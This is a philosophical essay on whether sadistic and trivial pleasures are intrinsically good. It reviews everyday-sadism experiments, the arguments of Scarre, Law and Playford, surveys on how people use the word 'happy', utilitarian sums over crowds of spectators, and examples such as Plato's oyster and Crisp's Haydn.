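Smart and Fletcher both rely on the claim that people who enjoy others' pain tend to cause more of it. Psychologists have tested this in the laboratory with people who are not criminals or patients but score high on questionnaires about enjoying cruelty, a trait they call everyday sadism. Since the researchers cannot let anyone be cruel to a real victim, they usually lead participants to believe they are doing harm.

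Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, told psychology students that the study was about tolerance for challenging jobs. The students could kill bugs, help the experimenter kill them, clean dirty toilets or endure pain from ice water. Those who chose to kill received three pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie, and a modified coffee grinder to drop them into. The grinder made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, and they all survived.

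Of the 71 students with usable data, about 27% chose to kill and another 27% chose to help. Students who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire, with items such as "Hurting people is exciting", were more likely to choose killing, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation. But the estimate was imprecise, and it lost statistical significance when Buckels and colleagues stopped controlling for gender and fear of bugs.

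Afterwards the students rated how happy, excited and aroused they felt. Among high scorers on sadism, those who had killed bugs reported more pleasure than those who had not. Among low scorers, killing made no significant difference. Part of the gap arose because high scorers who chose something else reported especially little pleasure. Buckels and colleagues suggest that these students may have regretted their choice, and that sadists may use cruelty to make up for a generally low mood.

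In a second study, 71 students played a reaction game against an opponent who did not exist. When they won a round, they could blast the opponent with unpleasant noise, choosing its volume and length. The opponent always set the students' noise to zero, so they had nothing to avenge. Some students could deliver the blast at once. Others first had to count how often a given letter appeared in nonsense text, a tedious task they could skip by giving up the blast.

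Buckels and colleagues also measured three other unpleasant traits: psychopathy (here, callousness and impulsiveness in people who are not criminals), narcissism, and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people). The table gives each trait's correlation with aggression after controlling for gender, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Trait | Strength of blasts when no work was needed | How often students worked in order to blast |
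|---|---|---|
| Sadism | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Psychopathy | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Narcissism | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Psychopathy predicted aggression as well as sadism did when aggression took no work, but sadism was the best predictor of working for it, as one would expect if sadists find hurting people rewarding. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because only 39 students were in the group that had to work. When Buckels and colleagues analyzed all the traits together, sadism fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08).

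*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reports eight studies with a total of 2,255 participants. People who scored higher on sadism were more aggressive, even to people who had not provoked them. They also felt more pleasure during the aggression, and this pleasure accounted statistically for much of the link between sadism and aggression. According to Chester's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, participants in several studies blasted someone with noise, and in another they decided how much hot sauce a person who hated spicy food would have to eat.

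In one of these studies, the experimenters told half the participants that the noise had given the victim a painful migraine, and the other half that it had been only slightly annoying. Sadists enjoyed the aggression more than other people did if they thought the victim had suffered, but less if they thought the noise had done no real harm. They were apparently enjoying what they took to be the victim's pain, rather than the noise or the winning.

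The evidence fits the hedonist's claim that cruel pleasure tends to go with harmful acts, and it suggests that people act partly for the sake of the pleasure. Sassenrath, Keller and colleagues (2024) later studied 2,653 people in *I Like It Because It Hurts You* and found that those who scored high on everyday sadism were more likely to blame victims. The blaming went with more pleasure in the suffering and less concern for the victim, and the pattern held in daily life as well as in questionnaires. So cruel pleasure may do some harm even in people who only watch. In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, people who scored high on everyday sadism were more willing to inflict the kinds of harm they had read about. Sadism scores correlated with this willingness at about 0.4, but with feeling good about the harm at only 0.13 and 0.22.

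The direction of cause and effect is less clear. Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, found that research in the field relies almost entirely on self-reports, and that high scorers "do not always behave like sadists". In one experiment they describe, participants killed more bugs after the experimenters had given them a negative attitude to bugs, but did not enjoy it more. So people can become more destructive without taking more pleasure in it. In another experiment, participants who had to grind five bugs at the start showed more favourable changes in mood than those who had to grind one. Killing seems to have led to the better feelings, whereas the hedonist's explanation needs pleasure to lead to killing, though both may happen.

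Smart's word "invariably" is therefore too strong. His explanation does not need it, because people could still learn to recoil from a trait that often leads to harm. But these experiments do not test his psychological claim, since their subjects were sadists and the claim is about the people who condemn them. A test would have to measure whether people condemn the enjoyment less once they are convinced that it does no harm.

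### How cruel pleasure feels afterwards

Bentham expected pain to follow malicious pleasure, and Chester and colleagues found something similar. Soon after acting aggressively, people who scored high on sadism reported more negative feelings, such as sadness and anger. Chester compares the effect to a hangover and suggests that sadists might look for another victim to feel better. If he is right, a hedonist can say that cruelty leaves even the cruel worse off and is likely to produce more victims.

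Aggression does not always leave this aftertaste. In *Emotional Regulation of Displaced Aggression in Provocative Situations*, an experiment with junior high school students, negative feelings fell after aggression. Buckels and colleagues found that sadists who had killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than sadists who had not. This does not contradict Chester, because a person can feel more pleasure than those who abstained and still be sadder or angrier than before.

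Greitemeyer, Weiß and Heuberger (2018), in *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games*, found a different pattern when the harm was fictional. In one study, everyday sadism was associated with attraction to a violent game but not to non-violent ones. In another, people who scored higher on sadism were in a better mood and had fewer negative feelings after playing a violent game. Greitemeyer and colleagues suggest that sadists benefit emotionally from such games. These correlations do not prove that the game improved anyone's mood, but they show no sign of the bad feelings afterward that Chester found.

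Hedonists therefore cannot assume that every cruel pleasure harms the person who feels it. This does not damage their theory of value, but it weakens their explanation of why cruel pleasure seems bad, because some of these pleasures may have no bad effects.

### Cruel pleasure without bad effects

The laboratory studies contain a mild version of Smart's deluded sadist. Students who told Buckels and colleagues that they felt happy and excited after believing they had ground up the bugs Muffin, Ike and Tootsie were happy about deaths that had not occurred. A hedonist has to say that their pleasure was good. It had no bad effects, except perhaps on their later moods or habits.

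We can imagine a cruel pleasure that doesn't even affect later moods or habits. An old man lies alone in a hospital bed, too weak to hurt anyone or even to speak. He hears a radio report of a famine, pictures the starving children and is delighted. He dies happily in his sleep an hour later, and nobody ever learns what he was thinking. His pleasure doesn't cause the famine, prevent anyone from helping or encourage him to do anything. His character may have led him to do great harm earlier in his life, but that harm would have been the same if he had slept through the broadcast.

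If an old man spends the last hour of his life delighting in a report of a famine, a hedonist who holds that only the effects of cruel pleasure are bad has no objection except that the famine is terrible, which it would have been anyway. This hedonist must say that the man's delight made the world slightly better, and that it would have been better still if he had lived to enjoy the next bulletin. Some people will accept this, as Smart presumably would. Anyone who thinks the delight made things worse, or added nothing good, is rejecting the claim that all pleasure is good in itself. Bad effects cannot explain that judgement away unless the person is still assuming effects that the case rules out.

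Hedonists will say that we recoil from the old man's pleasure because we have spent our lives among people whose cruelty had effects. This explanation shows at most that we would recoil even if hedonism were true, and we would also recoil if it were false. If a fire alarm always goes off at noon, we can't conclude from its ringing at noon that there is a fire, or that there isn't one. If the hedonists' explanation is right, we should give less weight to our recoil, but we still need another reason to think that the old man's pleasure is good.

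Most of the critics' case against the universal claim consists of such reactions, so a critic who fully accepted Smart's explanation would have little left to argue with. But the explanation is incomplete, as the example of the heroin user suggests, and nobody has shown that it accounts for all of our reaction to cruelty.

Smart does not feel "very moved to argue the point" with people who think sadistic pleasure is bad in itself, because he thinks there are enough other reasons to abhor sadism in all actual cases. Violent games make that claim less certain. Suppose a studio could make the victims in a game scream more convincingly, players who enjoy cruelty would enjoy the game more, and they would behave no worse afterwards. Whether that last condition is ever met is disputed, but if it were, a hedonist would have a reason to want the more convincing screams, while a follower of Moore would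 have a reason to leave them out.

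## Whether a sadist is better off for enjoying cruelty

A hedonist who wants more convincing screams in a violent game might argue that they would make players who enjoy cruelty better off, or that they would make the world better. Utilitarians usually infer the second claim from the first, because they think the value of a situation depends only on how well off the individuals in it are.

If a cruel pleasure does the sadist no good, hedonism is false as a theory of welfare. If the pleasure is good for the sadist but does not improve the world, hedonism is false as a theory of impersonal value, though it may still be true as a theory of welfare.

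### Scarre's argument from self-respect

Scarre (1992), in *Utilitarianism and Self-Respect*, and again in his book *Utilitarianism* (1996), argues that people who enjoy cruelty harm themselves as well as their victims. He is defending utilitarianism, but he gives up Bentham's view that only pleasure and pain matter, and he distinguishes pleasure from happiness. Law sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

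1. Nobody has well-being without self-respect.
2. Nobody has self-respect without respecting others.
3. People who enjoy others' suffering fail to respect them.
4. So more sadistic pleasure never means more well-being.

Scarre takes his account of self-respect from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people need a sense that they and their projects have value. Scarre says that without this sense, people get little satisfaction from being healthy or rich. He then argues that what makes a person worth respecting as a human being is something all human beings share. So a Roman who thinks it fine to throw a criminal to the lions for fun has to concede that it would not be very wrong for others to do the same to him, and he can hardly believe that and respect himself.

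On this view, even Smart's deluded sadist, whose victims are imaginary, is worse off for his tastes. Scarre contrasts him with a being who grieves over the same imaginary suffering. We could make the grieving being happy by correcting his beliefs, but the sadist would need a different character.

The obvious objection is that many cruel people think very well of themselves. Scarre discusses an Alabama sheriff, borrowed from the novelist James Baldwin, who treats Black people with contempt and may respect himself more for it. Scarre replies that the sheriff may like himself and still not be happy. He argues that the sheriff has never imagined what life is like for the people he despises, and that if he did, he would find kindness and affection more rewarding than scorn and gain a deeper self-respect from them.

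Law thinks this reply confuses having less of something with having none of it. The sheriff may be honest in business, good to his family and kind to animals, and respect himself for it. Perhaps he would respect himself more if he stopped despising people, but it doesn't follow that he has no self-respect now. Similarly, he might gain more from befriending people than from degrading them, and still gain something from degrading them.

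Upton (2000), in *Scarre on Evil Pleasures*, presents a similar point as a dilemma. Cruelty might damage a sadist's self-respect partly or completely. Partial damage is plausible but doesn't solve the problem, because a sadist who gains 10 from his pleasure and loses 4 in self-respect is still 6 better off. Complete damage would solve it, but Upton thinks that Scarre can only stipulate that the damage is complete, and that a utilitarian has no reason to accept the stipulation.

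Scarre denied that he was stipulating anything, answering that sadists enjoy the suffering of beings whose essential qualities are like their own, so they implicitly insult those qualities in themselves and cannot respect themselves *as human beings*. But the sheriff may respect himself as a sheriff, a father and a white man, and never think about whether he respects himself as a human being. Scarre still has to show that the sheriff is worse off without a kind of self-respect he doesn't miss.

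A hedonist can accept much of what Scarre says about self-respect. Like the pleasure of heroin, cruel pleasure might be good in itself even if it deprives people of the self-respect they need to enjoy anything else. To refute the claim that all pleasure is good in itself, Scarre needs to show that cruel pleasure adds nothing to the sadist's happiness, even apart from its harmful effects.

### Three people near a public torture

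Law argues that we should separate the question of which character it is best to have from whether a pleasure benefits the person who feels it. He describes three people near a public torture. A good woman sees it and is sickened, a sadist sees it and enjoys it, and another sadist, who would have enjoyed it just as much, walks past without noticing.

Law is willing to grant that the good woman is the best off in the long run, though he thinks nobody has proved it. Her character lets her enjoy friendship and other things that sadists may miss out on. But the two sadists are equally badly placed to enjoy those things, and only one of them has enjoyed the torture. Law concludes that the sadist who missed the torture is the worst off of the three, a conclusion he calls "as unavoidable as it is unpalatable".

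One might reply that the sadist who watched has harmed himself, because each cruel pleasure takes him further from virtue and so from true happiness. Law answers by supposing that both sadists are so hardened that one more afternoon of torture would not change their characters.

Another reply is that sadists are like addicts, who get a brief thrill and then a long period of guilt and self-loathing. The laboratory "hangover" that Chester described gives this some support. Law answers that we have no reason to think that all sadists suffer afterwards, or that they always suffer more than they enjoyed. Even if they do, there might be creatures who don't, and it would be strange if cruelty for fun were wrong only because sadists happen to hate themselves later. Above all, later misery would show only that the cruelty had both good and bad results for the sadist, and the pleasure would still be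 one of the good ones.

The last answer matters most for hedonism, and it holds however miserable the sadist becomes. But it also shows how little Law's example of three people can prove. A critic who thinks cruel pleasure is worthless will say the two hardened sadists are equally badly off, while a critic who thinks it is bad will say the one who watched is worse off. The example rules out explanations based on later harm, but it gives neither critic a reason to change their mind.

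Law therefore asks his opponents to explain why a sadist's pleasure does the sadist no good when the pleasure of reading a good book or scoring a goal does benefit us. He says these pleasures feel much the same, and the sadist's differs only in coming from something immoral. He thinks anyone who says that immoral pleasures do us no good, without giving a further reason, is assuming what they need to prove.

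### Playford's reply

Playford (2018), in *No, It Isn't*, tries to supply the further reason. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that cruel and innocent pleasures feel the same, but thinks it is a mistake to judge a pleasure apart from what produces it. If we have to kill a badly injured animal to end its suffering, we ought to do it but ought not to enjoy it. Yet it is good to give to charity and better to give cheerfully. A theory on which pleasure is always good cannot explain the first case, and a theory on which it is never good cannot explain the second.

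Playford suggests that our capacity for pleasure works properly when it responds to things that are good in themselves. When someone enjoys talking to a friend, the capacity is working as it should, and the pleasure is an additional good. When someone enjoys torture, the capacity is "attaching itself to the wrong sort of thing", and this malfunction is an additional evil. So he thinks that what he calls virtuous pleasure is intrinsically good, although pleasure as such is not. He admits that virtuous pleasure is an unusual intrinsic good, since people can have it only while pursuing some other good.

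A malfunction may not always be bad for the person who has it. Suppose an illness alters a patient's sense of taste so that bland hospital food is delicious to him. His sense of taste is malfunctioning, but he is surely better off when he eats. Playford could answer that eating is a good thing to enjoy, whatever makes the food taste good. But then the sadist's pleasure is bad because torture is a bad thing to enjoy, and the idea of malfunction adds little to the explanation.

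Playford also appeals to experiments from the mid-twentieth century in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. The rats pressed it up to 7,000 times an hour and ignored food, water and their own pups. The experimenters had to disconnect some to stop them starving. He thinks a human life spent like this would be bad, however pleasant. A hedonist can reply that much of the horror comes from the starvation and neglect, and in any case the rats were not enjoying anything cruel.

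### Making a sadist worse off

On Playford's view, the sadist who missed the torture was lucky. If cruel pleasure is bad for the person who feels it, losing it benefits him, and if it is merely worthless, losing it makes no difference to him. A hedonist can object that someone who wanted to hurt a sadist might well try to spoil his fun, which suggests that the pleasure is good for him.

Suppose a murderer in prison spends his evenings happily remembering his crimes. A guard whose brother he killed can put a drug in his tea that removes only this pleasure. He will still remember the murders but feel nothing. The guard wants him to be worse off, and the drug seems to achieve this. It would not do so if the pleasure were doing him no good.

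If the murderer noticed that something was missing, he might be frustrated, and his frustration would explain why he is worse off. We can suppose instead that he never notices. Many people will still think that the guard has taken something from him. This judgement is harder to dismiss because the guard himself makes it. Anyone who hates the murderer would be glad to believe that his pleasures are worthless to him, yet the guard finds no comfort in that thought while the murderer sits smiling in his cell.

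A defender of Playford can ask instead what someone who loves the murderer would want for him. His mother might be relieved, for his sake, that he no longer enjoys remembering the murders. But she may also hope that the change will lead to remorse, which would bring other benefits. And if she could give him an equal pleasure in music instead, she might choose the music simply because she thinks it a better pleasure. She could prefer the music and still think the cruel pleasure did him some good.

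The argument about the guard is therefore fairly strong against the view that cruel pleasure does the sadist no good, but it doesn't show that a cruel pleasure benefits him as much as an equally intense innocent one.

### Whether people call an immoral person happy

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what most of us would say about sadists. In *True Happiness* (2017), Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues asked people whether someone living an immoral life was happy. Psychologists who study happiness usually define it as a state of mind in which a person often feels good, rarely feels bad and is satisfied with their life.

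The researchers wrote pairs of stories about people who fitted this definition. In one version of a story, a nurse called Sarah feels good almost every day because she gives sick children vitamins that taste like gummy bears. In the other version, she feels just as good because she is poisoning the children, and she likes to think about it as she falls asleep. Other stories described a janitor and an uncle. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the person was happy. In the first study, the researchers kept only participants who accepted that the character felt good, rarely felt bad and was satisfied with life.

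| Who took part | What they rated | Morally good life | Morally bad life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 269 people who read one story each | "is happy" | 6.34 | 5.44 |
| 184 people who read both versions | "is happy" | 6.48 | 5.63 |
| 117 people who had watched a lecture about happiness | "is happy" | 6.27 | 3.88 |
| 203 people, some rating happiness and some rating feelings | "is happy" | 6.59 | 5.87 |
| The same 203 people | "feels good" | 6.60 | 6.57 |

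The first study included academics who did research on happiness, and they answered much like everyone else. Phillips and colleagues used the lecture study to test whether people simply begrudge bad people a good thing. Half the participants heard that happiness goes with health and creativity, and half heard that it goes with selfishness and discrimination. The second group came to think less of happiness, but the gap between ratings of good and bad characters did not shrink significantly. In another study, 201 people read about either a shallow liar or a violent white supremacist, and they rated the white supremacist as happier (5.74 against 5.23).

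The comparison in the last two rows is the most relevant to hedonism. Participants thought bad people felt as good as good people did, but were less willing to call the bad people happy. Phillips and colleagues conclude that the ordinary idea of happiness is partly moral.

Kneer and Haybron (2023), in *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, reanalysed the data and drew a different conclusion. They point out that even the bad characters' average rating was well above the midpoint of 4, so participants mostly thought these people were happy. Of those who read both versions, 67% gave the good and bad characters the same rating. The figure was about 80% for the nurse, but lower for the janitor, who steals from students to buy alcohol, and the uncle, who rapes his niece. Several people explained that the janitor was an alcoholic or that the uncle must be sick, which suggests they doubted that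 these men felt as good as the story said.

Kneer and Haybron gave 164 participants descriptions of cruelty that the character's society accepted. Participants compared a cheerful slave owner in the early nineteenth century with an equally cheerful doctor, or a warrior who tortured outsiders with a trader who treated them well. About four in five rated the good and bad men as equally happy. When the researchers asked directly what "happy" means, about four in five said it describes only a state of mind. An article from the Cognitive Science Society likewise reports that Americans think happiness requires inner harmony, but will call a bad person happy if that person is at peace.

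These results are awkward for Scarre, who says that the spectators at the Roman games were not truly happy, because most people don't seem to use the word as he does. But the results are weaker evidence about welfare. If "happy" describes only a state of mind, Playford can agree that the nurse who poisons children is happy and still say that her happiness does her no good. According to *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009), Haybron had earlier told people about a man who wrongly thinks his life is going well. They said he was happy but lacked well-being, so people can separate happiness from well-being.

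Researchers have also asked about welfare more directly, in a series of experiments with stories about socially accepted cruelty to outsiders. Most participants thought that a person's bad character made it much less true that they had a good life, but no less true that they were happy or well off. Law draws roughly the same distinction when he says that a life of evil pleasure may not be a good life, even if each pleasure adds to the person's well-being.

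None of these stories isolates the effect of a cruel pleasure on welfare, because the good and bad characters also differ in what they do and what kind of people they are. A closer test would be to describe Law's two hardened sadists to people and ask which had the better day. Even then, we would learn what people believe about welfare, and they may be wrong.

### Whether the sadist's benefit improves the world

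Even if a sadist's pleasure makes him better off, it may not make the world better. Law tests this by imagining two worlds. In one, a superhero fights crime and never hurts criminals more than he must, but he enjoys hurting them. In the other, an otherwise identical superhero does the same things without enjoying them. The criminals suffer equally in both worlds, and the public is equally safe. A utilitarian who counts the sadistic superhero's pleasure as a benefit to him must say that his world is better, which Law thinks seems wrong.

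The example resembles Fletcher's sadistic dentist, but it also creates a problem for the critics. The Pareto principle, which many economists and philosophers find obvious, says that a change is an improvement if it benefits someone and harms nobody. If the superhero is better off and nobody is worse off, anyone who denies that his world is better must reject this principle. A critic who wants to keep it has to agree with Scarre or Playford that the superhero doesn't benefit.

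When a cruel pleasure has a victim, the utilitarian can usually say that the victim loses more than the sadist gains. Playford writes that the victim's pain "will always outweigh the pleasure of the sadists", but this depends on how many sadists there are. If the victim's torment counts as −100 and each spectator's enjoyment as +5, the total is 0 with 20 spectators and +5 with 21.

The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare remarked that a victim's suffering is normally more intense than a sadist's pleasure. In this example it is 20 times as intense, yet the combined pleasure of 21 spectators still outweighs it. Scarre points out that the Colosseum held 50,000 people, and that if the victims' suffering had outweighed the crowd's pleasure, the Romans could in principle have reversed the result by building a larger amphitheatre. Law adds that the objection doesn't depend on pleasure ever outweighing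 suffering. When several men commit a rape together, most of us think each additional rapist makes the crime worse, but a utilitarian has to count each man's pleasure in the crime's favour.

The table shows what happens to the total if we count the spectators' pleasure in different ways.

| Number of spectators | In full (+5 each) | At one fifth (+1 each) | Not at all (0) | As bad (−1 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
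| 20 | 0 | −80 | −100 | −120 |
| 21 | +5 | −79 | −100 | −121 |
| 101 | +405 | +1 | −100 | −201 |
| 50,000 | +249,900 | +49,900 | −100 | −50,100 |

A discount of any size short of 100% only means that the organisers need a larger crowd.

A utilitarian can accept that tormenting one person before 21 delighted spectators is better than no show at all, and add that a harmless show would probably be better still. If the spectators would enjoy a chariot race just as much, its total is +105. But in a crowd of 50,000, the torment has the higher total if each person enjoys it just over 0.002 more than the race. The utilitarian who accepts this keeps the universal claim and a simple way of adding up value, but gives up the conviction that no audience, however large, could make the torment worthwhile.

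The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian who measured welfare by preferences, argued in 1977 that we should ignore antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He thought that utilitarian ethics rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. This is a good reason not to organise the show, but a weaker reason to ignore the superhero's enjoyment, since nobody has to help him hurt anyone more than is necessary. Harsanyi also gives up the idea that everything in a person's welfare counts, and he has to distinguish malice from, say, a football fan's delight at a rival team's defeat.

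Rawls excluded such pleasures for a different reason. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he argued that we should settle the principles of justice first, by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. They would agree to equal liberty, so someone who enjoys seeing others deprived of it has no claim to that enjoyment. Rawls can condemn the show without weighing pleasure against suffering, but he gives up the utilitarian idea that we can judge a society by adding up the good in it. His reason also applies only to pleasures that require an injustice, so it doesn't exclude the pleasure of a superhero who uses only justified force. And someone who accepts Rawls's view of justice can still hold that the spectators' pleasure is good for them.

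Even if cruel pleasure doesn't count, innocent pleasure can still outweigh a victim's pain. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man trapped in agony at a television station, whose colleagues can free him only by interrupting a football match that many people are watching. If each fan's pleasure counts as +5, 21 fans outweigh his pain too, although none of them is cruel. Anyone who thinks the colleagues should interrupt the match objects to adding small benefits together, and that objection may explain part of our reaction to the sadistic crowd. It can't explain our reaction to the superhero, so his case is the better test of whether cruel pleasure has impersonal value.

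Another option is to give benefits more weight when people deserve them and less when they don't. The sadistic spectators would then get little or no credit for their enjoyment. This gives up the utilitarian rule that equal benefits count equally, whoever receives them, and it can make the crowd problem worse, because the victims at the Roman games were often criminals. Scarre quotes Seneca, who imagined a spectator saying that a murderer deserved to die, and asked what the spectator had done to deserve having to watch. If the murderer's guilt halves the weight of his pain, it counts as −50, and eleven spectators whose pleasure counts in full are enough to make the total positive.

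If people deserve pleasure because of how they have lived, then a kind and honest spectator deserves to enjoy himself, and the superhero, who has spent his life protecting people, deserves it more than most. Their cruel pleasures would therefore count in full, or for even more. To avoid this, one could say that people never deserve to enjoy cruelty, however well they have lived. But then the value of the pleasure depends on what they are enjoying rather than on what they deserve.

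## Pleasure in trivial or degrading things

Critics say that if a man enjoys spending his afternoons counting blades of grass, his pleasure is worth little or nothing, because counting grass is worth nothing. Few claim that his pleasure makes anything worse, since counting grass hurts nobody and is not bad. With cruel pleasure, critics can point to the victim's pain, which hedonists agree is bad, and argue that delight in something bad is bad too.

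Pleasure in trivial things refutes the claim that all pleasure is good in itself only if it is worth nothing. But hedonists can't use Smart's explanation of our dislike of sadists here, because people who enjoy counting blades of grass do no harm. If their pleasure seems worthless, hedonists need another explanation.

Since Plato, some critics have used such cases to ask whether one trivial pleasure is worth having, others to ask whether a life with only such pleasures is good, and others to ask which of two lives we would choose. Answering one question often does not settle the others.

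### One small pleasure

Law considers fleeting pleasures, such as scratching or throwing a screwed-up piece of paper into a bin from across the room. In Law's example, Smith and Jones have identical lives, except that Smith gets one such pleasure. Law concludes that Smith has a little more well-being, so his life is very slightly better if both lives are good and very slightly less bad if both are bad.

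A critic might say that hitting the bin takes some skill, so Smith is enjoying a small achievement. But some pleasures are more pointless. Suppose a passenger is pleased to notice that the number on his bus ticket ends in 7. He doesn't think 7 is lucky, and he has forgotten the ticket by the next stop. If he had noticed the number and felt nothing, his day would have gone very slightly less well.

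The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people count any extra item as a bonus. This warning has more force here than it had against critics of cruel pleasure, because a bias towards extras would produce exactly Law's verdict. One way to test for the bias is to add an extra that gives no pleasure. If the passenger's ticket ends in 7 and he never looks at it, nobody thinks his day has gone better than if it had ended in 4. So people don't count every extra as a bonus, and here they seem to be counting the pleasure.

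In a passage from *Ethics* that Heathwood quotes, Moore made a more dramatic comparison between the state of mind of a drunkard who is "intensely pleased with breaking crockery" and that of a man who fully appreciates *King Lear*. Like Ewing's comparison between the torturer and the man among friends, this shows at most that one state of mind is better than the other. To test the universal claim, we should compare the drunkard with an equally drunk man who breaks the same plates and feels nothing. It is hard to see why the second man would be just as well off.

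### A life of nothing else

The oldest example is in Plato's *Gorgias*, where Callicles tells Socrates that a happy life consists in having large desires and satisfying them. Socrates compares the self-indulgent man to someone who has to refill leaky jars day and night. Callicles answers that a man whose jars stay full no longer feels pleasure and lives like a stone. Socrates then asks whether a man with an itch could live happily by scratching all his life. Callicles finds the question odd but agrees that the man would live pleasantly and therefore happily.

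Scratching an itch is a poor test of whether pleasure is good in itself, because the itch is unpleasant. If the itch counts as −5 and the relief as +6, each round leaves a person only 1 better off. A hedonist can therefore agree that a life of scratching is a poor one without thinking that any of the pleasure in it is worthless.

Socrates then asks about catamites, males who took the passive role in sex with men, which Greeks of the time thought disgraceful. Callicles asks him whether he isn't ashamed to bring up such topics. But Socrates has changed the subject from a trivial pleasure to a shameful one, and Callicles' embarrassment doesn't show that the pleasure is worthless. Many readers will no longer share his embarrassment, just as they no longer share Moore's horror of lust.

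The American philosopher Fred Feldman describes a man called Porky, who spends all his time in a pigsty having sex with the pigs. In Choi's *Avoiding the Swine*, Porky has no human relationships, learns nothing and has never felt pain. His pleasure therefore isn't relief from discomfort, and his life could contain a great deal of it. But the pigs may suffer, and most readers find the sex disgusting, so the example doesn't test the value of the pleasure alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a milder version, about someone who loves wallowing in mud and the company of pigs but finds opera dull. According to the encyclopedia, a hedonist can reasonably think this person would be better off in a sty than at the opera.

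In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls imagines an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls holds that a person's good depends on the plan of life it would be rational for that person to choose. So he accepts that counting grass is good for this man, provided that he can enjoy nothing else and nobody can change him.

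*A Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies 2025) defends a theory on which things can be good for us because we are disposed to take pleasure in them. On this theory, counting grass itself benefits the man, in addition to the pleasure he gets from it. Pallies would rather not exclude trivial objects from the theory, but says that anyone who finds this result implausible could do so. Pallies is also confident that pleasure itself is good for us. So one could say that the man benefits from his enjoyment but not from the counting. Showing that grass counting is worthless is therefore not enough to show that the enjoyment is worthless too.

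In *Good and Evil* (1970), the American philosopher Richard Taylor adapts the Greek myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever, only for it to roll down again each time. Taylor supposes that the gods, out of perverse mercy, give Sisyphus an overwhelming desire to roll stones, so that he spends eternity doing exactly what he wants. Taylor thought that Sisyphus's life would then have a meaning for him, and that this is the only kind of meaning a life can have.

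Susan Wolf replied in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) that a life is meaningful when a person loves things worth loving and engages with them. Rolling the stone is as futile as before, even if Sisyphus now feels fulfilled by it. In that case, she suggests, either he imagines value in it that isn't there, or the gods have dulled his mind so that he no longer notices what is missing.

Someone can agree with Wolf about meaning and still think that Sisyphus is better off if he enjoys himself. To test this fairly, we need to change Taylor's story in two ways. A person can compulsively want to do something without enjoying it, so we should stipulate that Sisyphus enjoys rolling the stone. And because the original Sisyphus is presumably miserable, part of what he gains is the end of his misery, so we should compare the happy Sisyphus with one who feels neither misery nor pleasure. I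 expect most people would think the happy one better off, if only somewhat, but anyone as worried as Wolf about what the gods have done to Sisyphus's mind may disagree.

Law's point about small pleasures also helps to explain why these lives seem poor. A pleasure can add to a person's well-being without making the whole life good. Every apple is nourishing, but a diet of only apples is bad because of what it leaves out. Similarly, a grass counter's life may be poor because it contains no friendship, knowledge or achievement, even though each pleasure in it does him some good.

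We can test whether the pleasure has value by taking it away. Suppose the man counts the same lawns for the same number of years but enjoys none of it. If the pleasure had been worthless, this life would be no worse than the original, but it seems much worse.

### Haydn and the oyster

In Plato's *Philebus*, Protarchus says that if he could enjoy the greatest pleasures all his life, he would need nothing else. Socrates asks him to imagine having those pleasures without memory, knowledge or true opinion. He would not know that he was enjoying himself, remember past pleasures or be able to foresee future ones, and Socrates says this would be the life of an oyster. Protarchus is speechless. When Socrates offers him a life of perfect wisdom without any pleasure or pain, he doesn't want that either.

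The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that pleasure has to be conscious, so a creature that isn't aware of its pleasure doesn't have any. Heathwood replies that people enjoy remembering and looking forward to their pleasures, so a life that includes knowledge will usually contain more pleasure. His reply is weaker if Socrates means that the oyster already has the greatest pleasures possible, since memory could then add no more. In any case, Socrates' argument is meant to show that pleasure is not all we need, which doesn't threaten the universal claim. Protarchus also refuses the life without pleasure, which suggests that he thinks pleasure is worth having.

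*Hedonism Reconsidered* (Crisp 2003) presents a harder choice. You are a soul in heaven, and an angel offers you a life on Earth as either the composer Joseph Haydn or an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, win fame, be cheerful and popular, and die at 77. The oyster will have only a mild sensual pleasure, like "floating very drunk in a warm bath". You ask for Haydn's life. The angel then offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

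If Haydn has 100 times as much pleasure in an average year as the oyster, the two lives contain the same amount of pleasure when the oyster is 7,700 years old. After that, a hedonist who counts only the quantity of pleasure must say the oyster's life is better. Many people would still choose Haydn's life, however long the oyster lived.

Heathwood points out that this is a problem for almost everybody. On nearly any plausible theory, harmless sensory pleasure has *some* value, and with enough time a tiny value can add up to more than any fixed amount of friendship and achievement. The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who was not a hedonist, described a similar oyster-like life in 1927 and concluded that it would be the better one.

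One can reject McTaggart's conclusion either by saying that the oyster's pleasure is worthless or by denying that enough small goods always add up to more than a large one. Only the first answer contradicts the claim that all pleasure is good in itself. The second also applies to Scanlon's football fans, whose small pleasures seem unable to outweigh a trapped man's agony, however many fans there are. So someone who would always choose Haydn's life need not think that the oyster's pleasure is worthless.

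Crisp defends hedonism partly in this second way. He imagines a woman who enjoys a glass of iced lemonade on a hot day and has also just read *Pride and Prejudice*. She may say that she would never enjoy any amount of lemonade as much as she enjoyed the novel's wit and its drawing of character. Crisp thinks that a hedonist can accept this, because it is still a judgement about what she enjoys. (John Stuart Mill's theory of higher pleasures has a similar aim.)

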